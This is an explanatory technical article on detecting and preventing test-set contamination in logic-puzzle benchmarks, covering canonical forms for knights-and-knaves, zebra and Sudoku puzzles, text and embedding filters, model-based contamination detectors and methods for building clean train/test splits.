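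The items in any zebra puzzle can be renamed so that item 1 of every category is in house 1, item 2 is in house 2 and so on. All puzzles of one size then have the same solution and differ only in their clues. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) overlooks this when it calls structural overlap between its zebra puzzles "vanishingly unlikely". Its model trained on 10,000 fresh puzzles in each of 40 rounds and was tested on 1,000 more from the same generator. The paper bases its claim on the number of possible puzzles, citing 22 categories of names, varied sizes, random solutions and random constraints. If renamed puzzles count as copies, however, the names and random solutions don't increase that number. With 30 types of clue, the claim is probably still right for large puzzles, but the smallest ones may repeat among 400,000, and the paper reports no check.

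A program must convert a puzzle's text back into logical clues before it can compute a canonical form. If it converted every clue correctly and the rewriting had preserved the logic, the disguised ZebraLogic copies that Spiesberger and colleagues made would have the same canonical form as the originals. Yet training on those copies barely raised scores.

### How few two-person puzzles there are

Comparing puzzles by meaning makes it possible to count them. Two people can be knights or knaves in four combinations, and for each one a reader can work out whether the two statements would be true. In Zoey and Oliver's puzzle:

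| Suppose that | Zoey's statement is | Oliver's statement is | So they would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are knights | False | False | Both knaves |
| Only Zoey is a knight | True | True | Both knights |
| Only Oliver is a knight | False | True | Only Oliver a knight |
| Both are knaves | True | False | Only Zoey a knight |

The supposition matches the result only in the third row, so that row is the solution. Any two-person puzzle can be written as a table like this one, which maps each of the four combinations to one of the same four. A solution is a combination that maps to itself. There are 4^4 = 256 possible tables.

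Any of the four combinations can be the solution, and each of the other three can map to any combination except itself (three ways each), so 4 × 3^3 = 108 maps have exactly one solution. Six of these maps stay the same when the two people trade places, and the other 102 form 51 pairs, so there are 51 + 6 = 57 kinds of puzzle.

The generator that Xie and colleagues used can produce all 57. A statement about two people can have only 16 different meanings, and the generator can express each with at most one "not", "and", "or", "if … then" or "if and only if".

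The published training set has 200 two-person puzzles. If all kinds were equally likely, the expected share of test puzzles with a copy in training would be 1 − (56/57)^200, or about 97%. The real share will differ somewhat because the generator doesn't produce all kinds equally often. The 17 puzzles contain five matching pairs, about twice as many as equal odds would predict, but the sample is too small to prove much. A text search would probably find none of the training copies, because the generator picks names at random and chooses one of 18 phrasings for each speaker. Even with fixed names and statements, a two-person puzzle has 18 × 18 = 324 wordings.

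Three people, each a truth-teller or a liar, have eight possible combinations. A puzzle's statements define a map from each combination to the truth values the statements would have under it. If the statements could have any meaning, 8 × 7^7 maps, or about 6.6 million, would have exactly one solution. Counting maps as the same when they differ only by swapping the people reduces these to about 1.1 million kinds, and 1,000 training puzzles would cover less than 0.1% of them.

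The published three-person puzzles are much less varied than that. Each statement combines at most two simple claims, so it can't depend on all three people. This leaves 38 possible meanings for a statement instead of 256: one that is always true, one that is always false, six about one person, and ten for each of the three pairs of people. Of the 38^3 = 54,872 combinations of three statements, 20,504 have exactly one solution, and they form about 3,500 kinds. With 1,000 training puzzles, about 25% of test puzzles would have a copy in the training set, or more if the draws are uneven.

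Overlap is probably not a problem for four-person puzzles. Each of the four statements has 70 possible meanings, which gives 24 million combinations. Even after removing those that don't have exactly one solution and merging reordered copies, there should be hundreds of thousands of distinct puzzles, and the expected overlap is well under 1%.

Shen and colleagues trained models on the dataset's puzzles with three to seven people, using 1,000 of each size, and tested them on 100 of each size from a set they describe as disjoint. If "disjoint" refers to the text or the stored code, about 25 of the 500 test puzzles probably still have the same meaning as a training puzzle. That is only 5% of the test, but nearly all of these would be three-person puzzles, so a separate score for that size could be misleading.

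### The Sudoku audit of July 2026

In a standard 9×9 Sudoku, the digits can be relabelled in 9! = 362,880 ways. The three rows within each horizontal band of boxes can be reordered, and so can the three bands, which gives (3!)^3 × 3! = 1,296 arrangements of the rows and, likewise, 1,296 of the columns. The whole grid can also be flipped across its diagonal. Together these give 1,296 × 1,296 × 2 = 3,359,232 rearrangements of the cells, and about 1.2 × 10^12 versions of a typical puzzle once relabelling is included.

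A 6×6 grid with 2×3 boxes can't be flipped across its diagonal, because its boxes aren't square. It has 3,456 rearrangements and 720 relabellings. A 4×4 grid has 128 rearrangements and 24 relabellings, which make 3,072 combinations. According to *What must be built in?*, these combinations reduce the 288 completed 4×4 grids to two types, one with 96 grids and the other with 192.

*Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* used the full set of symmetries to check its own training and test puzzles for overlap. It computed a hash that stays the same when the digits are relabelled, which avoids trying all 362,880 relabellings. One such hash comes from renumbering the digits in the order in which they first appear. The 4×4 puzzle 0000 1004 2001 3142 and its relabelled copy 0000 4001 2004 3412 then both become 0000 1002 3001 4123. The audit looked for matching hashes across every rearrangement of the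 cells allowed by the symmetries, which for 180 test grids of size 9×9 means about 600 million rearranged grids. It confirmed each match with an exact comparison, because different grids can occasionally share a hash.

| Grid | Training and test puzzles | Test solutions found verbatim in training | Test solutions found after allowing symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1,700 and 300 | 298 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
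| 6×6 | 1,020 and 180 | 0 of 180 | 180 of 180 |
| 9×9 | test set of 180 | 0 | 0 |

The generator had already rejected identical puzzles, so a search for exact duplicates would have found none at any of the three sizes. In a harder 6×6 test, with 14 clues per puzzle instead of 20, 179 of the 180 solutions matched training solutions after allowing for symmetries. The audit checked two 9×9 datasets and found no shared puzzles or solutions, with or without relabelling and rearrangement. This is expected by chance, since there are 5,472,730,538 essentially different 9×9 grids.

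The 6×6 result is less serious than it sounds, because the audit counted equivalent solutions, not equivalent puzzles. Puzzles with equivalent solutions can still differ in which cells they give as clues. There are over seven billion ways to choose 20 clue cells out of 36, so hardly any of the 180 test puzzles can have had an equivalent among the 1,020 training puzzles. A model could benefit from the overlap only if it recognised a stored solution grid from about half of its cells, after the grid had been relabelled and rearranged.

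*Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* also states that no 6×6 split can avoid equivalent solutions, because there are only about fifty essentially different grids. In practice this is true of a random split, but a split could avoid them by reserving several of the fifty types for testing and training on the rest. *What must be built in?* does this even at 4×4, by training on grids of the larger type and testing on grids of the smaller type. However, that test is easier in one respect, because puzzles on the smaller type never need more than three rounds of simple deduction, while those on the larger type can need five.

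Other researchers have found ways to look for symmetric copies that need less computation or are more flexible. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (2026) turns each puzzle into a graph, a network of points and connections, and tests whether two graphs have the same structure. It found one symmetric duplicate within two well-known public lists of hard puzzles. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) took 10,000 validation puzzles from the large Sudoku-Extreme collection, after excluding exact matches to 1,000 base training puzzles and any "potential duplicates" under Sudoku's symmetries. If a quick check can't settle whether two puzzles are equivalent, removing every possible match is safe because a collection that large has plenty of replacements.

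### How loose the definition should be

A copy inflates a score only if the model can use it, and there is good evidence that some networks can't use symmetric copies. *What must be built in?* held out 58 of the 288 completed 4×4 grids, each a relabelled version of some training grid. Small networks trained to produce whole solutions still did much worse on puzzles from the held-out grids than on new puzzles from the training grids, because they had largely memorised particular grids.

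*Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* demonstrates this more directly. A small network trained without relabelled puzzles solved 76.1% of the harder 6×6 test. It then received each puzzle in eight random relabellings, and a digit remained a candidate if the network kept it in any of them. The same network now solved all 180 puzzles. Running the original version of each puzzle eight times did not correct the mistakes. The network therefore gave different answers to equivalent puzzles, so it was unlikely to recognise a training puzzle in relabelled form.

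The main argument for a looser definition is that training can remove this limitation. Training on relabelled puzzles raised the 9×9 network's accuracy from below 1% to 96.5%, and the share of correct digits among those it filled in on its first attempt rose from about 58% to over 99%. A network that has learned to treat digits as interchangeable may well be able to use a relabelled copy of a test puzzle.

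But the test behind the 96.5% had no overlap with the training puzzles under any symmetry, so the relabelled puzzles could only have helped as practice, and the result is not an example of inflation. The effect also depended on the network's design. On 6×6 puzzles, with the same amount of training, relabelling raised one design's score from 98.9% to 100% and lowered an older design's from 49.4% to zero. Both networks work directly on a grid of possible digits, so the results don't show how a language model would handle a Sudoku written as text.

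For language models, the better evidence comes from knights-and-knaves puzzles. The models that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned did better with most changes of wording than with changes of logic, so changing the names does little to make a puzzle new to a model. The exception was exchanging the roles of knights and knaves, even though the underlying puzzle and its solution stayed the same. Renamed copies should therefore count as copies, but it is less clear that role-exchanged ones should.

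A benchmark's makers also have to plan for models that don't exist yet, which is a reason to choose a looser definition wherever it removes few test puzzles. In 9×9 Sudoku it removes almost none, because independently generated puzzles are practically never equivalent. At 6×6, removing equivalent puzzles also shrinks the test set very little, but removing every puzzle with an equivalent solution would have emptied it in the 2026 audit. Shared solutions at that size are better treated as practice than as copying.

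No definition of "the same puzzle" is satisfactory for two-person knights-and-knaves puzzles. Removing test puzzles whose text matches a training puzzle still leaves nearly every kind of puzzle in both sets, while removing those that match in meaning leaves only about 3% of the test puzzles. Recognising a familiar kind is hardly easier than solving the puzzle, which only requires checking four possible assignments of knight and knave. A high score can show that a model has learned these puzzles, but it can't distinguish a model that reasons from one that has stored 57 answers.

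## Searching training text for copies of test puzzles

Canonical forms make copies easy to find when every puzzle is stored in a structured format. But most training data is plain text, and a puzzle may appear in the middle of a web page or a fine-tuning example. Developers with trillions of words to search therefore usually compare the text itself.

### Shared runs of words and characters

The most common method looks for runs of consecutive words, often 13, that a training document shares with a test item. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open pretraining dataset, gives the steps:

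1. Convert the benchmark text to lower case, split it into words, and drop "stop words", which are common words such as "the" and "is".
2. List every run of 13 remaining words in each test item.
3. Delete runs that contain boilerplate, such as exam instructions, and runs that also occur in the benchmark's own training set.
4. Store a hash of each remaining run, and scan the training text for matches.

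Knights-and-knaves puzzles show why the third step matters. The two-person puzzles in Xie and colleagues' dataset all start with the same 24 words, beginning "A very special island is inhabited only by knights and knaves", so any two share at least 12 runs of 13 words. A rule that removes every training document sharing a 13-word run with a test puzzle would remove all of these puzzles, even those that are only practice.

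Requiring more matches doesn't solve the problem, because the puzzles are short. To find texts that a model had not trained on, *OLMo-Detect* rejected any text with at least 20% of its runs in the training data. The puzzle about Zoey and Oliver has 58 words and so 46 runs. The opening alone accounts for 12 of them, or 26%.

Deleting the runs that also occur in the benchmark's training set removes the shared opening, but it can hide real copies. If that training set contains a verbatim copy of a test puzzle, all of the puzzle's runs disappear from the index, and the scan cannot find the puzzle anywhere. The method also cannot be applied to a benchmark without a training set, such as ZebraLogic.

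Dropping stop words can make statements with different meanings identical. Standard lists of stop words include "and", "or", "if" and "not", which determine the logic of a knights-and-knaves puzzle. Without them, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave" and "Oliver is a knight or Jacob is a knave" both become "oliver knight jacob knave".

For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and punctuation, picked three random 50-character strings from each test item, and searched the training data for any of them. In Zoey and Oliver's puzzle, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the three strings falls entirely within the shared opening. That string would match every two-person puzzle in the dataset.

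Once the shared wording is excluded, both methods miss copies in which the characters' names have been changed. Apart from the opening and the closing question, a two-person puzzle mentions a name every few words, so almost every run of 13 words contains a name and no longer matches when the names change.

Developers still rely on this kind of search. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the training data for items from 208 benchmarks, using runs of eight instead of 13. Its developers acknowledge that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated items. The highest match rate in any data source was 0.026% of documents.

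A rate of this kind counts training documents instead of test puzzles, so it can be low even when much of a benchmark appears in the training data. The roughly 495 ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data covered half the benchmark, but would make up only 0.29% of the prompts if each appeared once. A rate can also be high because of false positives. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another report on open models, the filter removed 17.41% of one multilingual dataset (60,367 of 346,751 examples), and the developers attribute most of these removals to false positives.

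### MinHash

MinHash finds documents that are similar overall, even if no long run matches. It is based on Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For text, the items are usually short overlapping runs of words. Calculating J for every pair of documents would take too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function assigns each run an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number is J, because every run in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents' smallest numbers match only if both documents contain that run. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions where two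 signatures have the same number estimates J.

Comparing every pair of signatures would still be slow. Banding avoids this by dividing each signature into b bands of r numbers. The program compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. They agree on a particular band with probability J^r, so the probability that they become a candidate pair is

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With r = 5 and b = 20, a pair with J = 0.8 has a 99.96% chance of becoming a candidate, and a pair with J = 0.5 has a 47% chance.

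For example, in a puzzle about Sebastian and Grace, Sebastian says "Sebastian is a knight or Grace is a knight", and he is the only knight. The puzzle about Aria and Benjamin is the same except for the names. Changing "or" to "and" in Sebastian's statement makes Grace the only knight instead. The similarities below are based on runs of three words.

| Text compared with Sebastian and Grace's puzzle | Same puzzle? | Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
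|---|---|---|---|
| The same text with "or" changed to "and" | No | 0.90 | Almost 100% |
| Aria and Benjamin's puzzle | Yes | 0.51 | 50% |
| Zoey and Oliver's puzzle | No | 0.45 | 31% |

A threshold of 0.8 would remove the puzzle with a different answer and keep the copy. A threshold of 0.5 would barely catch the copy, and the shared opening and closing make even a different puzzle nearly as similar. No threshold separates copies from other puzzles here, because the closest match is not a copy.

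### Embeddings and a language-model judge

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing these lists can reveal a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model with eight billion parameters to search Olmo 3's training data for programming problems. They embedded all the fine-tuning, preference and reinforcement-learning data for the Instruct models and a 1% sample of the earlier data, about 260 GB of text in total. This took two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. For each test item, they took up to 100 candidates per dataset from the closest 0.1% of matches and used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each was a semantic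 duplicate. They then checked the flagged pairs with a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro.

The second step was necessary because similar embeddings don't guarantee a duplicate. Fewer than 1% of the programming pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, but was only 60% to 85% even above 0.8.

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. But when the test task was a special case of the training task, it missed 16.5% of pairs for MBPP and 30.4% for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

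Even a false-positive rate of 5.5% is a problem when duplicates are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidate pairs are duplicates, the judge would find about 960 of them but would also flag up to 5,445 other pairs, so as few as 15% of the flagged pairs would be duplicates. A second check is therefore worthwhile.

Embeddings are probably less useful for generated puzzles. All puzzles of one type have nearly the same subject and wording, so a close match is poor evidence that two puzzles are the same. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for ZebraLogic puzzles, they found the exact copies and a few semantic duplicates, but most of the other close matches were much easier zebra puzzles.

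A language-model judge could in principle compare two puzzles clue by clue, but one that compares them only for overall similarity could easily miss the change from "or" to "and". The error rates above come from programming tasks, and nobody has reported equivalent rates for logic puzzles.

### How published filters did on known duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also reproduced several developers' filters and ran them on the duplicate programming pairs they had confirmed. The table gives the share of these pairs that each filter removed.

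| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Runs of 13 words, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with J of at least 0.8, plus runs of 13 words | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined, including two designed for code | 10.87% | 0.57% |

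No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and developers disclose few other kinds. In the nine model reports that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, every filter described in any detail worked by matching text. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned comparing meaning, and it did not explain how.

These percentages may not carry over to puzzles, mainly because problems that shared only an algorithm were counted as duplicates. Such problems, which had different statements, made up 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs. A text filter cannot recognise these pairs. Two logic puzzles that share only a solving method are not copies under any useful definition, so a fair test on puzzles would leave such pairs out.

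The filters still missed many closer copies. Spiesberger and colleagues classed 15.3% of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs, or about 176, as restated almost word for word. All the filters together removed only 125 pairs, so they must have missed at least 51 of the restated ones.

Another reason for caution is that the Olmo team had removed benchmark matches from the midtraining data before Spiesberger and colleagues searched it. The easiest duplicates to find may already have been gone, which would make text filters look worse than they are.

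For puzzles copied in bulk from a published test set, text filters should work much better than these figures suggest. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data were verbatim copies, and a search for long runs of matching words would almost certainly have found them. Ettinger and colleagues had a suitable tool, which samples runs of words at regular intervals and checks further when one matches a benchmark. They concentrated on midtraining data, citing evidence that models memorise most near the end of training. Reinforcement learning comes after midtraining, so the same evidence is a reason to search that data too.

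### A two-stage search for puzzles

One remedy is to use text matching only to find candidates and then compare them more carefully. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes the training of medical language models, compares only text in both steps. A training sample becomes a candidate if it shares any run of eight tokens with a test item. The program then aligns the two texts token by token and removes the sample if their normalised difference is at most 0.5.

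This procedure ignores chance matches between medical questions but would fail on knights-and-knaves puzzles. Zoey and Oliver's puzzle shares 34 of its 58 words with every other two-person puzzle, 24 in the opening and ten in the closing question. The difference, measured in words, is therefore at most 0.41, so the program would remove every two-person puzzle as a copy.

The second stage for puzzles should compare logic instead:

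1. **Collect every text that might contain a puzzle of the right type.** A rough filter might keep anything that mentions knights and knaves, or any string of 81 digits for Sudoku. The standard opening that causes false matches in a 13-word search is useful here. An embedding search with a low threshold can add puzzles with a different story, such as the one about sound and faulty machines.
2. **Translate each candidate into logical clues.** A short program can do this for text from a known generator, which uses a limited number of phrasings. Other texts need a language model.
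3. **Solve the translated puzzle.** If it has no solution or several, or if its solution differs from the answer in the training data, the translation is probably wrong and someone should check it.
4. **Compute the canonical form and look it up** among those of the test puzzles.

The third step catches more errors in larger puzzles. If a faulty translation behaved like a set of random statements, it would have the recorded answer as its only solution about 11% of the time in puzzles with two people and 0.14% in puzzles with eight. Real errors usually affect only one clue, so more of them would pass the check.

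Comparing canonical forms would match Aria and Benjamin's puzzle to Sebastian and Grace's and reject the version with "and". It would also find prompts that a language model had reworded without changing the logic. It would miss a web page that gives only half the clues or discusses only the solution, so an exact text search is still worth running too.

Nobody has published error rates for such a search on a large training collection. A developer could measure how many copies the search misses by planting disguised test puzzles in the data and counting how many it finds. If it finds 90 of 100 planted copies and 45 real ones, the data probably contains about 50 real copies. This estimate assumes that the real copies are no better disguised than the planted ones.

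### When only the model is available

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so some methods look for traces of training in the model itself. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context). It relies on how a model's predictions change when the model is first given another item from the same dataset. The extra item usually improves predictions on an unfamiliar dataset, because it shows the model what the text looks like. If the model has memorised the dataset, the item adds little and can interfere with recall.

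For each item x, CoDeC measures the average log-probability that the model assigns to the item's tokens, which is higher when the model finds the text more predictable. It then puts a randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front and measures x again. The change is

Δ(x) = log-probability with the extra item − log-probability without it

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. If the log-probability falls for 850 of 1,000 puzzles, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence of it, and scores in between as ambiguous. They also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because varied datasets can produce fairly high scores without contamination.

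In its main test, CoDeC separated datasets that models had trained on from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. Some of the separation may come from differences in the type of text, because the training datasets were mostly broad collections such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks, books and news. A more closely matched comparison used competition mathematics problems from before and after six models' training cutoffs. The median CoDeC score was only 5 to 15 points lower for the newer problems.

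*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), an independent evaluation, identifies scale and distribution shift (a difference in kind between the datasets compared) as causes of failure in contamination detectors. CoDeC also has a known problem with at least one model, GPT-OSS 20B. It gives that model a score above 99% on every dataset, whether or not the model was trained on it.

CoDeC is harder to interpret for logic puzzles, partly because it responds to training on related data as well as on the test items. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the score also became high for MMLU questions the model had not been trained on. A model trained on other puzzles from the same generator as the test puzzles might therefore look contaminated.

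Second, the shared wording of generated puzzles could lower the score. A dataset of one text repeated many times scores 0% even if the model trained on it, because the extra item reveals the text that follows. Real puzzle sets are more varied, and in one test the score barely changed with as few as eight different texts repeated 16 times each. Still, the extra puzzle would make the standard opening easier to predict. Leaving the opening out of the measurement might help, since CoDeC works on partial texts, but Zawalski and colleagues did not test this on logic puzzles.

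*OLMo-Detect* suggests that the second problem is serious. One method it tested, ReCaLL, also puts extra text in front of an item, on the assumption that this disrupts predictions more for texts the model trained on than for others. On school mathematics problems with a rigid format, the effect reversed because the extra problem acted as a worked example, and the AUC fell to about 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

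CoDeC judges whole datasets, so it can't identify which puzzles to remove. Methods that judge single items are much less reliable. The best of the 18 methods in *OLMo-Detect* reached an average AUC of only 0.68, although several did far better on school mathematics problems from purpose-built datasets. Most of these methods, like CoDeC, normally need the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which many companies do not provide. Three of the 18 need only generated text, but their average AUCs were 0.49 to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

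Test puzzles that leak into reinforcement-learning data are especially hard to detect from a model's probabilities, because reinforcement learning rewards successful answers instead of making the training text itself more probable. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, trained two seven-billion-parameter models on knights-and-knaves puzzles and then tried to identify the training puzzles. Five existing detection methods had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.54, no better than guessing.

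The paper's own method, Self-Critique, has a model solve a puzzle, then solve it again in a different way. It compares the model's uncertainty at each point in the two answers, on the theory that a model will have trouble departing from reasoning that training rewarded. Self-Critique scored 0.66 and 0.63 on the same puzzles, but it averaged 0.47 in *OLMo-Detect*, which used other kinds of preference and reinforcement-learning data. For a leak like the one in Olmo 3, dependably finding the copied puzzles still requires access to the training data.

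## Making a clean split

Dataset builders can find copies far more easily than outsiders can, because they have every puzzle in a structured format before publishing. They can then decide which puzzles belong together and split the data so that no test puzzle has a copy in training.

### The steps in order

Suppose a builder has generated 1,100 three-person knights-and-knaves puzzles and wants about 1,000 for training and 100 for testing. Compared by meaning, such puzzles come in only about 3,500 kinds, so a random split would leave about a quarter of the test puzzles with a copy in training. Six steps avoid this:

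1. State the definition of a copy. Here, two puzzles are copies if their statements have the same meaning after the people are renamed. The builder should settle this before seeing any scores, because the choice can change them.
2. Compute the canonical form of every puzzle under that definition.
3. Group the puzzles that share a canonical form. The 1,100 puzzles would fall into about 940 groups, most of them containing a single puzzle.
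4. Assign whole groups to one side. The builder picks 100 groups at random for the test, keeps one puzzle from each, and discards the 17 or so left over. All the other groups go to training.
5. Augment the training puzzles, if at all, only now.
6. Audit the finished files. A program reads the puzzles back from the published text, recomputes their canonical forms and confirms that none appears on both sides.

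Augmentation is safe at step 5 if it uses only changes that the definition ignores, because every new version then belongs to the same group as its original. Rewriting puzzles with a language model is riskier, because a mistake in one clue produces a different puzzle, which might match a test puzzle. The final audit would catch such a match.

Bai, Izermine and colleagues (2026) followed much the same order with mazes in *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models*. They generated 12,000 candidates of each size and removed duplicates by comparing only the walls, ignoring where the route starts and ends. This is sensible because two routes through one maze can share most of their length. They then shuffled the rest, took 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and added no augmented versions. The duplicate check doesn't catch rotated or mirrored copies, but this hardly matters here. A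 10×10 grid allows more than 10^42 mazes of this type, so chance duplicates are very unlikely even if rotated and mirrored copies are counted.

### When matches come in pairs

Canonical forms sort puzzles into groups automatically. Text similarity and language-model judges only compare two puzzles at a time, and puzzle A may match B, and B may match C, even though A doesn't match C. If A is put in the test set and C in the training set, B will have a match in the opposite set whichever one it is put in.

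The usual solution is to treat the puzzles as points in a network and draw a line between each matching pair. All the points linked by a chain of lines form a connected component. With matches A–B, B–C and D–E, the components are {A, B, C} and {D, E}. If the builder puts each component entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, no match crosses the split.

Chains of matches can make components far too large. In the puzzle about Sebastian and Grace, changing "or" to "and" gives a different puzzle whose text similarity to the original is 0.90. After enough small changes like this, the chain connects puzzles that share little beyond their standard opening.

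Surprisingly few false matches are enough to join most of the puzzles into one component. If one pair in 5,000 matches by mistake, at random, among 10,000 puzzles, each puzzle has two false matches on average. By a standard result about random networks, one component would then contain about 80% of the puzzles. At one pair in 20,000, the largest component would usually have a few dozen puzzles at most. A very large component starts to form when the average passes one false match per puzzle. Real mistakes are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but a builder should always look at the largest component before splitting.

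Even correct matches can link too many puzzles together if the definition of a match is loose. In 4×4 Sudoku, linking all puzzles that have the same solution or are equivalent under the grid's symmetries would leave just two components.

The best remedy is to confirm each match with a canonical form before linking the two puzzles. Without one, the builder can choose the test puzzles first and then delete their direct matches from training. With two matches per puzzle, a test of 500 would remove at most about 1,000 of the 10,000 puzzles. Some test puzzles would still be connected to training puzzles through a deleted one, but none would match a training puzzle directly.

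### A random split of letter sums

The letter sums that Shen and colleagues generated show the effect of a slightly too strict definition. Each puzzle adds two numbers written with exactly three different letters. The first number has three to five digits, and the second is the same length or up to two digits shorter. Removing renamed copies left 27,834 puzzles. Of these, the 22,672 with a single solution were split at random into 22,172 for training and 500 for testing.

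The check for renamed letters can leave several disguised copies of the same sum in the dataset. For example, 505 + 550 = 1055 becomes ABA + AAB = CBAA. Swapping the last letters of the two numbers being added gives ABB + AAA = CBAA, and reversing the order of the two numbers in each puzzle gives two more versions. If all four are in the dataset and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is over 99.99%.

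To compute a canonical form that covers these swaps, a program sorts the two letters in each column, repeats this for each of the six ways of naming three letters, and keeps the version that comes first alphabetically. If the numbers differ in length, the program should leave the shorter number's leading column unsorted, because a swap there can change which letters may stand for zero.

Grouping would not have removed much training data. If the groups contained four puzzles on average, the 22,672 puzzles would form about 5,700 groups. Taking one test puzzle from each of 500 groups and discarding the other 1,500 puzzles in those groups would still leave over 20,600 for training.

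Shen and colleagues used these puzzles to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that also trains repeatedly on the model's earlier correct answers. The overlap affects both methods, so the comparison should be more reliable than the scores. The overlap could still favour the version with repetition, which gives the model more chances to memorise training puzzles.

### The 4×4 Sudoku split behind d1 and SPG

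Diffusion language models start from a masked answer and fill it in over several passes. Two methods for training them use the same Sudoku data but split it differently. In *d1*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained on a million different 4×4 puzzles and tested on 256 random puzzles from the same generator. The training puzzles cover all 288 possible solutions, so every test solution also appears in training.

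Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) split the data again in *SPG* to prevent this. They chose 200 of the 288 solutions at random and trained on the 694,006 puzzles that lead to them. They tested on 256 puzzles, two or three for each of the other 88 solutions. They also made sure that none of the three solved examples in their prompts shared a solution with a test puzzle. This is worthwhile because a model can copy from its prompt as well as from its training data.

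Wang and colleagues write that the new split guarantees that a model can't solve the test puzzles "merely by memorizing possible answers". This is true of exact answers, but the 288 solutions form only 12 families of 24 relabelled versions of the same solution.

Nearly every test solution must have a member of its family in the training set. Each has 23 relabelled versions, and on average 16 of them are among the 200 training solutions. The chance that a given test solution has none there is about one in ten trillion. A model that had stored one grid from each family and could relabel it would be able to produce the solution to every test puzzle.

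The puzzles overlap less than the solutions because the training run used only a small part of the data. If every puzzle with a single solution is equally likely, about 70% of the test puzzles have a relabelled copy among the 694,006 puzzles. But the published settings (2,500 updates, four for each batch of 16 puzzles) imply that training used only about 10,000 of them, which lowers the expected share to under 2%. Those 10,000 puzzles still include each training solution about 50 times.

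Holding out whole families would have solved the relabelling problem while keeping almost the same proportions, with 192 solutions from eight families for training and 96 from the other four for testing. But rearranging rows and columns would still turn some training grids into test grids. Preventing that too requires training on one of the two fully distinct types of grid and testing on the other, as *What must be built in?* did.

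It is unclear how much the new split changed scores. The wd1 method's published score was 76.4% on d1's split, but it scored only 32.1% when Wang and colleagues reran it on theirs. The model may have scored lower because it could no longer recall puzzles from training, but Wang and colleagues had also added the three examples to the prompt, and the rerun may have differed in other ways. The d1 method without its preliminary fine-tuning stage rose from 12.9% to 32.5%. The examples explain most of that rise, since the untrained model went from 6.7% to 27.7%. Measuring the effect of the split would require training the same method on both versions of the data with the same prompt.

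Later work has not consistently used the new split. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, trained on the original million puzzles and again drew 256 test puzzles from the same generator. They report 94.3% for their method and 94.0% for SPG. They note under the table that SPG had three examples in its prompt and their method had none, but they do not mention that SPG's test solutions were new. The examples make SPG's test easier and the new solutions may make it harder, so the 0.3-point lead does not show which method is better.

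The page for the *4x4 Sudoku Dataset* presents it as the dataset from both papers. Its test set has 500 puzzles, but both papers describe test sets of 256, so a score on the 500 is not directly comparable with the scores in either paper.

### Four ways to repair an existing split

If a published dataset is found to contain copies, it can be repaired in four ways. These differ in whether they help with a model that has already been trained and in how they affect comparisons with earlier papers.

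| Repair | Works for an already trained model? | Preserves comparison with earlier papers? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the copies from training and retrain | No | Partly: the test is the same, but earlier models trained with the copies |
| Delete the copies from the test set | Yes, if someone can search its training data | Yes, if earlier results are available for each puzzle |
| Split all the puzzles again | No | No, unless someone retrains the earlier models |
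| Generate new test puzzles and reject copies | Yes | Only for earlier models that researchers can still run |

Retraining without the copies is the most complete repair, but its cost limits it to small models and to developers with large budgets.

Deleting copies from the test set takes the least work, and it is the only option that can correct old scores without running a model again. But different models may have trained on different test puzzles, so to compare several models on the same puzzles, researchers have to remove every puzzle that any of the models trained on. If three models each trained on a different random 30% of a test, only 34% of it would be left. The remaining puzzles may also be unrepresentative. Removing the ZebraLogic copies found in Olmo 3's data would leave a test with a larger share of small puzzles, which are easier.

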